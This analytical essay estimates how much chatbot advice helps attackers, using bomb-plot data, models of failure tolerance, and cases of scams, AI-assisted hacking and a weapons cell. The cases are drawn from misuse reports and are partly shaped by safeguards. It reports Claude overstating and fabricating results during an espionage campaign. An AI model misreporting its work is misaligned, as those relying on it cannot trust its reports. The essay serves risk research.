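Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy keeps apart the people who need to pool their knowledge. Secret programmes divide their staff into compartments so that no one can betray the whole programme, which means a scientist may never learn that a colleague working nearby has already solved the same problem. They also promote people for loyalty. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she recalls that South Africa put a dentist in charge of one facility because he was loyal to the programme's head. Her earlier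 article, *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), found the same constraints in small programmes, including Aum Shinrikyo's, as in large ones.

She also questions the value of persistence. Skill with one organism transfers poorly to another, so a group that fails with one and switches, as Aum Shinrikyo did, has to start almost from scratch. Repeated attempts improve a group's skill only if each builds on the last, as happened when the IRA's engineers kept returning to the same weapon.

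She illustrates how people acquire such skills with a story from physics. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported such high measurements of the quality of sapphire that Western scientists suspected them of making the numbers up. The Soviet scientists hung the sapphire from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a Russian visitor to a British laboratory showed his hosts that the trick was to use grease from human skin instead of animal fat. The British scientists still needed about a year to match the results themselves. She suggests that they kept trying because they had seen that it could be done.

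The story involves two kinds of missing knowledge. The type of grease was a fact that anyone who knew it mattered could have written in a sentence. The year of practice afterwards was needed to develop skill. A well-informed adviser could have supplied only the fact.

### How often do bomb plots fail?

Case studies can't establish how common each cause of failure is. Benda and Doctor come closer with a dataset of 110 federal prosecutions from 2009 to 2024 for terrorist bomb plots or attacks in the United States. Police and intelligence services stopped 80% of the plots before the attack began. About 11% succeeded, and about 9% failed because of a technical or operational mistake.

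The authorities stopped about 88 of the plots. Of the remaining 22 or so, 12 succeeded and 10 failed. If perfect advice had prevented all 10 failures and the authorities had still stopped the same 88 plots, the success rate would have risen from 11% to 20%, a risk ratio of about 1.8. For these plotters, the authorities were a much larger obstacle than technical error.

That calculation probably understates the technical obstacles. Many of the people the police stopped might have failed anyway. In about 35% of all cases, the plotters had got no further than acquiring materials. In 2010 a man in Portland, Oregon, tried to detonate a car bomb he thought was real, but undercover agents had given him a fake, so his case doesn't show whether he could have built a real one. The data also omit anyone who tried to make a bomb, failed and gave up without attracting attention. AI advice might affect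 how many plotters the police catch or how many people try, but most of these cases predate the wide use of chatbots, so the data can't show either effect.

In *Modelling improvised explosive device attacks in the West*, Grant and Stewart (2017) estimated that terrorists using home-made bombs in Western countries had an operational effectiveness of about 7%, and that existing countermeasures reduced the risk by about 22%. They applied probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use to estimate the chance that a complicated system will fail, to a database kept by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland.

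The similarity between the 7% and Benda and Doctor's 11% may be a coincidence. The two studies cover different countries and years, and START's database leaves out most plots that the police stop before an attack begins. Such plots make up most of the American court cases. This omission may also be why the countermeasures in Grant and Stewart's study seem so much less effective than the American police.

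Grant and Stewart also found that these attackers were not generally adaptive. RAND found the opposite in the IRA and Jemaah Islamiyah, but the findings are compatible because RAND picked groups that were good at learning. The typical bomber in a Western country seems to have lacked an organisation that could learn from one person's failure and help the next person improve.

### Would a chatbot have made a difference?

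In an interview summarised by George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says she thinks know-how will remain a barrier. She argues that new tools create new problems that take expertise to solve, and that a novice whose work fails can't tell whether they or the tool caused the failure. She doubts that a machine could ever capture an experienced scientist's sense of whether cells look healthy. She does not rule out that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, but she wants analysts to estimate how much it would help, be it 0%, 0.5% or 10%, and she accepts that 10% would be a lot.

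Rodriguez and colleagues instead expect that a novice who returns to a chatbot after each setback can partly replace a teacher with feedback. The IRA's mortars are the best historical support for this view, since its engineers improved the weapon mainly by studying its failures. The reader who compiled the extracts from her book also doubts that the barriers will survive future progress in biotechnology.

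I think the disagreement depends largely on what a failure reveals.

The makers of a shell that lands in the wrong field can see roughly what to change. When Aum Shinrikyo's mice stayed healthy, the group could tell only that something was wrong, and the fault could have been in any of several steps. Such feedback is of little use without someone who can interpret it. A chatbot could help if its diagnosis is right, but could set the group back if it sends them to fix the wrong step. Jia and colleagues place the diagnosis of undocumented failures at the hardest end of their spectrum of skills, so a novice is also least able to check the chatbot's answer here.

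The historical record can't settle whether an adviser who could answer questions would have helped, because few terrorists have ever had an expert to consult, and manuals can't answer questions. The Soviet plant that had its product's designers on site still took five years, which suggests that good advice alone does not make such work quick. But the plant was trying to manufacture a weapon for an army, so its experience may not apply to terrorists.

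The record is also small and unrepresentative. Bleek warns against generalising from Aum Shinrikyo, an exceptionally strange group that accounts for most of the evidence on terrorists and biological weapons. Groups that gave up quietly are missing from the record, which makes success look more common than it was. The record also leaves out the many people who have the skills but no wish to attack anyone, so the work looks harder than it would be for them.

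It is especially hard to extrapolate from failures that had several causes, each sufficient on its own. If any one of four obstacles would have been enough to stop Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme, better advice on only one of them would not have helped, but an adviser who helped with all four might have made a difference. Laboratory trials can test part of this directly by giving novices a chatbot and seeing which obstacles remain.

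## Which attackers can afford to fail?

The IRA's engineers could learn from their failed mortars because the group survived the failures. Most attackers have less room for error, and how much depends on the kind of attack. If a stranger ignores a scam email, the scammer loses almost nothing. A hacker who fails to get into a company's network loses some hours of work and may have alerted the company. Someone making a bomb at home could lose their savings, their hands or their life, and a neighbour who notices something odd may call the police.

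Money and time run out gradually, so attackers can see the end coming, but even a first failure can injure or expose them. Exposure to the police or the target's defenders is often the most serious risk, because an arrest ends the campaign however much money is left. Most of the American bomb plots that Benda and Doctor studied ended in arrest.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with chance p, and that each failure has a chance c of ending the campaign, for example because the police arrest the attacker. If the campaign survives, the attacker tries again with the same chances. An attempt can succeed (with chance p), fail and end the campaign (with chance (1 − p)c), or fail without consequences. A failure without consequences only leads to another attempt, so it drops out of the calculation:

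Chance of eventual success = p / (p + (1 − p)c)

The table shows what happens when better advice doubles p from 10% to 20%.

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Eventual success if p is 10% | Eventual success if p is 20% | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 96% | 1.05 |
| 5% | 69% | 83% | 1.2 |
| 17% | 40% | 60% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 18% | 33% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 10% | 20% | 2 |

More accurate help makes the largest relative difference to attackers who can least tolerate failure. It doubles the chance of success for an attacker who gets only one attempt, while an attacker who can fail almost indefinitely would have succeeded anyway. In percentage points, though, the gain is largest in the middle of the table, at 20 points, compared with 14 when c is 5% and 10 when there is only one attempt.

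Even poor help is good enough for an attacker who can usually try again after failing. If advice works once in 100 attempts and one failure in 1,000 ends the campaign, the attacker has a 91% chance of eventually succeeding. That chance falls to 2% if half of failures end the campaign.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds of eventual success are the odds of succeeding in one attempt, divided by c. Halving c therefore helps an attacker as much as doubling the odds of each attempt, so advice that makes failures safer or quieter can be as useful as advice that makes success more likely.

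Bad advice can lower an attacker's chance of eventual success even if it raises the chance per attempt. An attacker with a 10% chance of success per attempt and a 20% chance that each failure ends the campaign has a 36% chance of eventually succeeding. Suppose a chatbot doubles the chance per attempt, but some of its mistakes injure people or attract attention, so the chance that a failure ends the campaign rises to 50%. The chance of eventual success then falls to 33%. A study that measured only single attempts would report a risk ratio of 2, even though the help left this attacker slightly worse off.

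The formula treats p and c as constant, but attackers can learn from failures, which raises p, and defenders can become more alert, which raises c. It also describes the risk of arrest better than it describes a fixed budget. If c is 5%, an attacker can fail 20 times on average, but the campaign may end after the first failure. Someone who can pay for exactly 20 attempts and faces no other risk has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once if p is 10%, compared with 69% in the table.

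Persistence is worthless if p is zero. An attacker who repeats the same critical error every time will fail every time.

### Fraud and phishing

Online scammers come closest to being able to fail for free. The standard account of their economics is by Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, considers an attacker who gains G from each person who falls for the scam and loses C on each person who does not. Attacking everyone is profitable only if the share of people who would fall for it is greater than

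C / (G + C)

If 1% of people would fall for a scam, a success must bring in at least 99 times what a failure costs for the scammer to break even. When failures cost practically nothing, as with spam, a scammer can make money from almost any population that contains some victims. Herley assumes that attackers on the internet face a negligible risk of arrest, so cost is their main constraint.

Sending the first scam email costs almost nothing, but the scammer must then spend hours corresponding with each person who replies, and most of them eventually realise it is a scam. In "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?", Herley argues that a ridiculous story about Nigerian millions drives away everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer does not waste time on people who will never pay.

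Even scammers can run out of money. In one of Herley's examples, an attacker has $10,000, each attempt costs $20, and one person in 1,000 is a real prospect. The attacker has a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a single victim. An attacker who does run out can't tell whether the plan was flawed or just unlucky.

Chatbots reduce the cost of corresponding with potential victims, so a scammer who uses one can make more money even if the chatbot is much less competent than a person. Suppose that a successful scam brings in $1,980 and a failed conversation costs $20 of someone's time. The scammer breaks even if one in every 100 people is a potential victim. If a chatbot cuts the cost of a failed conversation to 20 cents, one in about 10,000 is enough. Even if the chatbot failed in nine out of ten conversations that a human scammer would have won, the scammer would need only about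 one potential victim in 1,000.

A large case that Anthropic disrupted in 2026 follows this pattern. The company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.4 million messages to at least 25,000 people, or more than 90 per person. The studio advertised the service as fully human, and users who ran out of messages had to pay for more.

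The AI could not make live video calls, so the studio mixed in real people, about one for every three personas, to reassure users who had doubts. The studio's software also tracked users who had begun to suspect a bot. The operators evidently expected the AI to fail with some users and planned for it, and losing one suspicious user out of 25,000 did them little harm.

If conversation takes less effort, scammers have less reason to scare off sceptical people, and their messages should become more plausible. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives some sign of this, describing scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages that might be more engaging and less obviously the work of a non-native speaker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a scam network apparently based in Cambodia tried to use AI to make its existing work more efficient and free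 of errors. For these users, the AI's mistakes should be compared with the mistakes they made without it.

Chatbots also weaken a possible defence against scams. Herley calculated that when victims are rare, making them ten times rarer can reduce the number an attacker finds by a factor of 1,000, and he proposed planting fake victims to waste scammers' time. Fake victims waste much less of a scammer's time when a chatbot handles the conversation.

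Low costs do not guarantee results, however. Anthropic also found a French advertising company that had used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, in around 20 languages. Most of the articles attracted little visible interest from real readers, though the operation might have found an audience later if Anthropic had not stopped it early.

### Breaking into computer networks

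A failed attempt to break into a network sets an attacker back more than an ignored email does, because it can alert the defenders, who may then block the attacker or repair the weakness. But hackers can attack many organisations at once, often from a country where the victim's police cannot arrest them. If attacks on 30 organisations each have an independent 10% chance of success, there is a 96% chance that at least one will succeed.

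In the best-known case, a group used Claude in September 2025 against about 30 technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic, which believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, estimates in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that the AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes that security experts doubted this figure.

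Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its results and occasionally made them up. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check all its results, and Anthropic regards such errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Still, the group got into a handful of its targets and stole data. A false report of a working password is a recoverable error, since anyone can check it by trying the password. Such errors slowed the attackers down, but they apparently had enough time. This point largely holds even if the sceptics are right that the AI did less of the work than Anthropic estimates. The AI would then have been less important to the campaign, but its mistakes still didn't stop the attackers.

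According to Anthropic, a single French-speaking activist used Claude in the spring of 2026 to attack 42 political parties, media outlets, think tanks and related organisations in Europe, and got into at least 14 of them. Although as many as two thirds of the attacks failed, the activist still stole data that included records of party donors and members, and applications from students, some of them minors. The activist also published a service in which anyone could look up people linked to a political movement by name.

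Anthropic believes that campaigns of this size would have required a skilled team a year earlier. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) draws on a year of Anthropic's investigations to question the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication is a good guide to how dangerous they are.

AI also seems to reduce what attackers lose when they fail. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used AI to resume work quickly after security software detected its tools, so detection set it back less. Many attackers run AI on stolen accounts, so the victims pay for the failed attempts and the activity appears under their names. Anthropic concludes that AI reduces attackers' costs while leaving their potential gains about the same, and that targets once not worth attacking now are, as Herley's formula predicts when C falls.

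Another actor in the same report attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to gain access to a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. The actor tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed. Being able to keep trying makes success likely only if each attempt has some chance of working, and these attempts may have had none.

Hackers are much less tolerant of failure when their plan depends on a secret, because a single discovery can end every attempt that relies on it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports the first case in which Google believes that criminals used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. The criminals planned to use it against many victims at once, but Google discovered the flaw first and worked with the software's maker, which may have prevented the attack.

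The AI also made a mistake in this case, adding a made-up severity rating for the flaw to the criminals' code. The rating did not affect whether the code worked, but it helped convince Google that an AI had written the code.

### Lone violent attackers

People who plan violence alone usually have little money and no one to replace them, and face a serious risk of arrest. Those who expect to die in the attack get only one attempt. They belong near the bottom of the table, where doubling the chance of success in one attempt almost doubles the chance of eventual success.

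Attackers can sometimes practise beforehand, and failures in practice do less damage to their plans if nobody notices them, which is why secrecy matters so much to them. In the Portland case of 2010, undercover agents supplied the plotter's bomb. A plotter who relies on a chatbot avoids the risk that his helper is an undercover agent, though the conversation leaves a record.

Two American attackers in 2025 left such records, which investigators described after the explosions. On New Year's Day, a US Army special forces soldier shot himself just before blowing up a rented vehicle outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* reports that he used ChatGPT for research while planning the attack. The local sheriff called this a "game changer" and said it was the first US case he knew of in which ChatGPT had helped someone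 build such a device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had provided already public information and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities.

Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025) reports that seven people had minor injuries and that the hotel had virtually no damage. It also reports that the sheriff thought the attacker had probably planned something more destructive. The sheriff's explanation for the limited damage did not involve ChatGPT, so there is no evidence that bad advice was to blame.

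This attack may not have failed. The soldier's notes called it a stunt meant as a "wake up call" for the country, and it made news around the world. The chance of success in the formula depends on what the attacker wants, but the public also cares about anyone hurt in the attempt. An attack can fall well short of the plan and still hurt people and spread fear, as Aum Shinrikyo's gas attack in Matsumoto did.

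The second attack was much more destructive. In May 2025, a man detonated a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself. The Los Angeles Times' *Palm Springs accomplice fled to Europe after supplying ingredient for bomb* (2025) reports that four other people were injured and that the FBI called it probably its largest bombing scene ever in Southern California. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* says that the blast destroyed the clinic's building, and that records from an AI chat application show that the bomber was researching explosives almost four months before the attack.

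He had other help. Prosecutors allege that a man who shared his views sent him supplies, stayed with him for two weeks and joined him in experiments in his garage. Law enforcement sources told the Los Angeles Times that the bomber was skilled with explosives and had built rockets for years. An FBI official said the police had not been tracking either man.

He therefore had privacy, months of time, practical experience and someone to work with. A person with all of these can tolerate a lot of bad advice, because they can find mistakes in private before the attack. It is not publicly known whether the chatbot gave him any bad advice.

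### Mass-casualty weapons

For weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, each attempt may take months or years, cost a lot and endanger the people doing the work. Larger projects are also harder to keep secret. Both p and c are therefore likely to be bad for the attacker, although nobody knows their values.

Suppose that a small group has a 1% chance of success per attempt and a 50% chance that each failure ends its efforts. Its chance of eventual success is about 2%. Better advice that doubles the chance per attempt would raise this to about 4%, which roughly doubles the risk but still leaves the group with about a 96% chance of failure.

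Now suppose the group keeps its original 1% chance per attempt but has much more money and less attentive police, so that c is 5%. It eventually succeeds 17% of the time. Doubling the chance per attempt raises that to 29%, a gain of 12 percentage points instead of two. In this example, failure tolerance matters more than accuracy, and the same imperfect help adds the most risk when it reaches a group that can already keep going after repeated failures, as Aum Shinrikyo did for years.

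The 17% is probably too high because it assumes a c of 5%, which allows 20 failures on average. If each attempt takes a year, few groups will stay together long enough to make 20. With only five attempts and no other risk, the chance of success would be about 5%, or 10% with the better advice. AI could also let a group make more attempts by speeding up each one, even if it made none of them more likely to work.

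The closest documented example of an armed group failing and trying again with AI involves conventional weapons. Anthropic found a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guided weapons. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but not all. The cell carried out a field test, which appears to have failed, and within hours it asked Claude what had gone wrong.

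Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever had a working weapon. But the cell's members could test a rocket and discuss the result without being arrested, which few plotters in London or Los Angeles could do. A failed test mostly gives such a group information. By the time Anthropic banned the cell's accounts, the group had built simulation tools that did not depend on Claude.

The evidence on biology is more ambiguous. The same report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it does not take the cases as a sign that an AI-assisted biological attack is imminent. In one case, the company's safeguards limited a researcher to its weakest models, which helped mainly with clerical work, data analysis and planning.

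In another case, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave researchers access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it, but the operator was back within days. A failure that leads to a ban is much easier to recover from than one that leads to an arrest, unless the company also alerts the authorities, as Anthropic did here.

### What the cases cannot show

None of these cases shows how much AI helped, because nobody knows what the same people would have done without it. The Las Vegas attacker was a decorated special forces soldier, and the information ChatGPT gave him was available elsewhere. The Palm Springs bomber already knew about explosives. Either might have done the same damage with a search engine, or might have given up in frustration. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers typically combine AI with ordinary tools such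 as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use more than one AI model, which makes it even harder to isolate what any one tool contributed.

Success rates have the same problem. The activist who got into 14 of 42 organisations had a success rate of at least a third, but there is no comparison group, so the risk ratio is unknown and could even be below 1. Without AI, a careful hacker might have had time to attack only six organisations and got into three of them. In that case, AI would have lowered the success rate but raised the number of victims from three to 14. For attackers who can tolerate failure, uplift may consist mostly of extra attempts, which a success rate does not measure.

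Anthropic tries to assess uplift by judging how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each operation. Its investigators saw what the attackers did with Claude but had to imagine the rest. The company also says it chose its most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, which favours attackers who achieved something. Anthropic is also reporting on its own product, and it has reasons to show both that the product is powerful and that its safeguards work.

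The largest gap in these reports is the absence of people whom AI did not help. Someone who got a wrong answer from a chatbot, wasted a month and gave up would appear only if the company noticed the conversation, and even then the company would rarely learn what happened afterward. The police usually examine a person's chat records only once they have a reason to investigate. The public record therefore contains several attackers who succeeded despite an AI's mistakes and almost none whom those mistakes stopped, and this would be true even if the second group were actually far larger than the first.

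## Can attackers tell good advice from bad?

The hackers who used Claude against about 30 organisations in 2025 could check a password by trying it, but most advice is harder to check.

Suppose a chatbot tells a car owner to tighten a bolt to a torque that is far too high. A mechanic may know enough to recognise the mistake, while a first-time owner can check the figure against the manual, or try it and see whether the bolt snaps.

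### Judging and comparing

People mostly ask about things they do not know, so experts are better able to judge advice from their own knowledge. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much knowledge helps. The researchers asked students 30 difficult questions, mostly about physics and probability, each with two possible answers. Each student then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to defend, often the wrong one.

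The first conversation was about a question the student felt sure about. When the student and the chatbot disagreed, the chatbot persuaded the student 84% of the time if the chatbot was right and 57% of the time if the student was right, so real knowledge gave some protection. On the questions students felt least sure about, the chatbot was about as persuasive with a wrong answer as with a right one.

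Even experts can be misled by bad AI advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each doctor worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT. For some doctors its suggestions were error-free, and for others the researchers had inserted serious mistakes. About 70% of the doctors consulted it, and the group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower. The trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, aimed to find out whether such doctors are still vulnerable when they are free to ignore the chatbot, and the lower scores indicate that they are.

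Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, also reports that a model's errors misled some participants with graduate training. The study had only 12 participants, and the difference between those with and without the model was not statistically significant.

People who can't judge the advice themselves can compare it with another source. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gave 308 people difficult questions along with a chatbot's prepared answers. They followed fewer wrong answers when the chatbot listed its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Explanations in general made people follow the chatbot more, whether it was right or wrong.

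But people often miss the error even when they can use a search engine. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with two possible answers, and an AI answer that was wrong half the time. Participants could open links and search Google before deciding. Those who saw the plain AI answers were right 82% of the time when the AI was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong, which is barely better than guessing. The researchers chose questions that a quick search would not settle, but an attacker is likely to need help with such questions too.

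Attackers also have fewer sources for checking advice than most people do. A car owner can ask a mechanic, but someone who asks a chemist about a bomb risks being reported to the police. Asking a second chatbot is more discreet, but it may make the same mistakes as the first.

### Fast and slow feedback

An attacker can test advice by trying it, which requires neither expertise nor a second source. How well this works depends on how soon the result comes, how much the attacker loses if the attempt fails, and how clearly the result shows what went wrong.

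Software usually does well on all of these. Someone who runs a program often finds out within seconds whether it works, may get an error message showing where it failed, and can run it again for free. A laboratory experiment can take days or weeks and use up supplies. If it fails, a novice may not know whether to blame the advice or themselves, much as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said of new tools.

Suppose that a chatbot's advice on one step is wrong 20% of the time, and that wrong advice never works. If the step is a piece of software, the computer follows the instructions exactly, so a single failure is strong evidence that they were wrong. Now suppose that the step is laboratory work, and that the novice's clumsiness ruins half of all attempts even when the advice is right. After k failures in a row, the chance that the advice is wrong is

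0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5^k)

The probability that the chatbot misled the novice is 33% after one failure, 50% after two and 89% after five. If each attempt takes two weeks, the novice needs ten weeks to reach 89%. A programmer whose failures were just as ambiguous, but whose attempts took ten minutes each, would get there in under an hour.

The chatbot is equally unreliable in all these cases, but its errors are a smaller obstacle to a hacker than to someone working in a laboratory. Mistakes in computing are mostly a nuisance, while a single mistake in biology can use up much of an attacker's tolerance for failure.

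There are exceptions. Code that works on a hacker's own computer may fail on the victim's network, and a program with a serious fault can still run smoothly. A scammer who gets no reply does not learn why. A test explosion gives a quick and clear result, but people nearby can hear it. Some biological work is done entirely on computers, which give answers sooner, but their predictions may still fail in the laboratory.

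### Misuse and disuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley reviewed how people work with automation and distinguished misuse, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it. Misuse can lead people to stop monitoring the machine or to make biased decisions. They found that disuse commonly comes from false alarms, which often happen because designers did not consider how rare the problem they wanted to detect was.

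For example, suppose one car in 1,000 has a certain fault. A warning light comes on in every faulty car, but also in 5% of healthy ones. About 98% of the warnings will be false, so drivers, including the few whose cars have the fault, will learn to ignore the light.

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), explain both errors as poor calibration, meaning that people's trust in a machine does not match its capabilities. Overtrust is more trust than those capabilities justify, and distrust is less. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. The same people can make both errors. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), note that operators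 often underuse automated aids and also rely on them too much.

Lee and See add that trust can vary in precision. A person with good "resolution" trusts a capable machine much more than a poor one, and a person with good "specificity" trusts some of a machine's functions more than others. Specificity is hard to achieve with a chatbot, which may answer one question correctly and the next one wrongly in the same tone. Someone who knows that a chatbot is right 80% of the time has well-calibrated trust in it overall, but still doesn't know which answers to reject.

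### Do people learn when to distrust a chatbot?

Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn from a chatbot's record. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student. The table shows how often students adopted its answer then, depending on whether they had found out the correct answer after each earlier conversation.

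| Experiment | Feedback | Chatbot previously always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third, conversations only | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Third, conversations only | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

In the first two experiments, the student felt very unsure about the last question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% of students would have switched answers by chance. In the third, the student had answered the last question correctly and with great confidence, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer.

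Without feedback, students did not learn from the chatbot's record. The gap between 38% and 48% in the last row could easily be due to chance. Feedback made a large difference, but 61% of students in the first experiment still adopted the chatbot's next answer after feedback had exposed four errors. Students trusted the chatbot from the start, and their trust fell as they saw its mistakes.

The conversation itself seems to have helped mislead students. In the third experiment, the chatbot persuaded 42% of students when it could discuss the question and 17% when it only stated an answer. A web page with the same mistake might therefore mislead fewer people.

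These experiments put people in a harder position than ordinary use does. The researchers told the chatbot to be as persuasive as it could, even when defending a falsehood, whereas a chatbot that is merely mistaken may give in when challenged. The students also had no way to test its claims.

The results suggest that fast feedback helps a hacker notice mistakes and learn which advice to doubt. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback outside an experiment may come late, or depend on so many factors that nobody can confidently blame the adviser. A novice in a laboratory often gets such feedback, and probably learns more slowly than a hacker when to distrust the chatbot.

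Even immediate feedback does not always prevent overreliance. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles across three experiments. Some participants could consult a chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled, and did so on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong. People also became more confident after using it, even when it had misled them. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback after each puzzle did not eliminate overreliance.

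If those two figures held at any error rate, the chatbot would raise people's average score as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time (15 ÷ 40). People do not need to be good at spotting mistakes to benefit from a chatbot on average. But an attacker needs every step to work, and a higher average score does not guarantee that.

### Warnings and stated uncertainty

A chatbot could warn users that it can make mistakes or state how sure it is. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, showed 186 medical students advice that disagreed with their diagnosis of a case. Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with a prominent warning on display and 15.3% without one.

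Villavicencio and colleagues tested more detailed signals of uncertainty. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw uncertain words highlighted. None of these signals made people more accurate. Participants got 66% of the questions right without uncertainty information, and between 62% and 65% with it.

Two of the displays may even have made things worse. Highlighting words raised the share of AI answers that people accepted from 67% to 73%. With a score on each step, people opened a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%. The researchers suggest that people thought they could judge the answer from the scores, so they felt less need to look elsewhere. Relying on the scores is risky because models are often overconfident in their wrong answers.

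Earlier research that Villavicencio and colleagues summarise was more encouraging. Some studies found that stated uncertainty made people slow down and think, and one found that the words "I'm not sure, but" reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal phrase did. The format evidently matters, but it is not yet clear which works best on hard questions.

Confident wording can lead people to rely on wrong answers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) tested bilingual people on difficult geography questions and calculated the risk of overreliance by multiplying the chance that people rely on a confidently worded answer by the rate at which such answers are wrong. The risk was high in every language tested, and nearly 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English.

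A plausible wrong answer can also hold people back more than a refusal, because people who are refused know that something is missing. Zhang and colleagues observed that giving novices false information that sounded right was often more effective than refusing to answer their questions.

### The Oxford study of medical advice

A chatbot can also fail to help someone even when it could answer correctly on its own. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 people in Britain and asked them to imagine having symptoms drawn from ten scenarios written by three doctors. Participants had to name the medical conditions they might have and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a comparison group could use whatever they normally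 would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

When given the scenarios directly, the chatbots named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time.

The comparison group was better than the chatbot users at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of success. The two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do. The chatbots' risk ratio was therefore below 1 for the diagnosis and about 1 for the decision, even though the chatbots working alone did much better than the people.

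Part of the loss occurred before the chatbots gave any advice. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the user's first message left out important information in 16. Only seven of those 16 users mentioned further symptoms later. The chatbots named a relevant condition in only about 69% of all the conversations.

When the chatbots did suggest a correct condition, users left it out of their final answer about half the time. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users' final lists were 39% correct, so they picked out the good suggestions only slightly better than chance. The University of Oxford said in its statement on the study that users struggled to distinguish good information from bad.

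The chatbots were inconsistent too. Two users described the symptoms of a dangerous bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care. When the researchers asked people to justify their choices, one person said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Some participants were less trusting. One apparently held back some symptoms to test the chatbot's suggestions against them later, and others steered the conversation away from its mistakes. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient, the model named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. Tests that simulate the user can therefore make a chatbot look more helpful than it is.

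### Discarding good advice

People who know that a chatbot makes mistakes may also reject its correct advice. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time, and people overrode it in 30.5% of cases. About two thirds of those overrides were of correct advice. If each question had one right answer, the participants could have been right at most 64% of the time, compared with 75% if they had accepted all of the AI's advice.

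Some versions of the interface gave people more information about the advice. This changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad. With one version, people followed 68% of the correct advice and overrode 44% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77% of the correct advice but overrode only 35% of the wrong advice.

If a question has two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one gives the right one. For a chatbot that is right with probability r, a user's own judgement then improves on accepting everything only if

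(chance of rejecting wrong advice) / (chance of rejecting right advice) > r / (1 − r)

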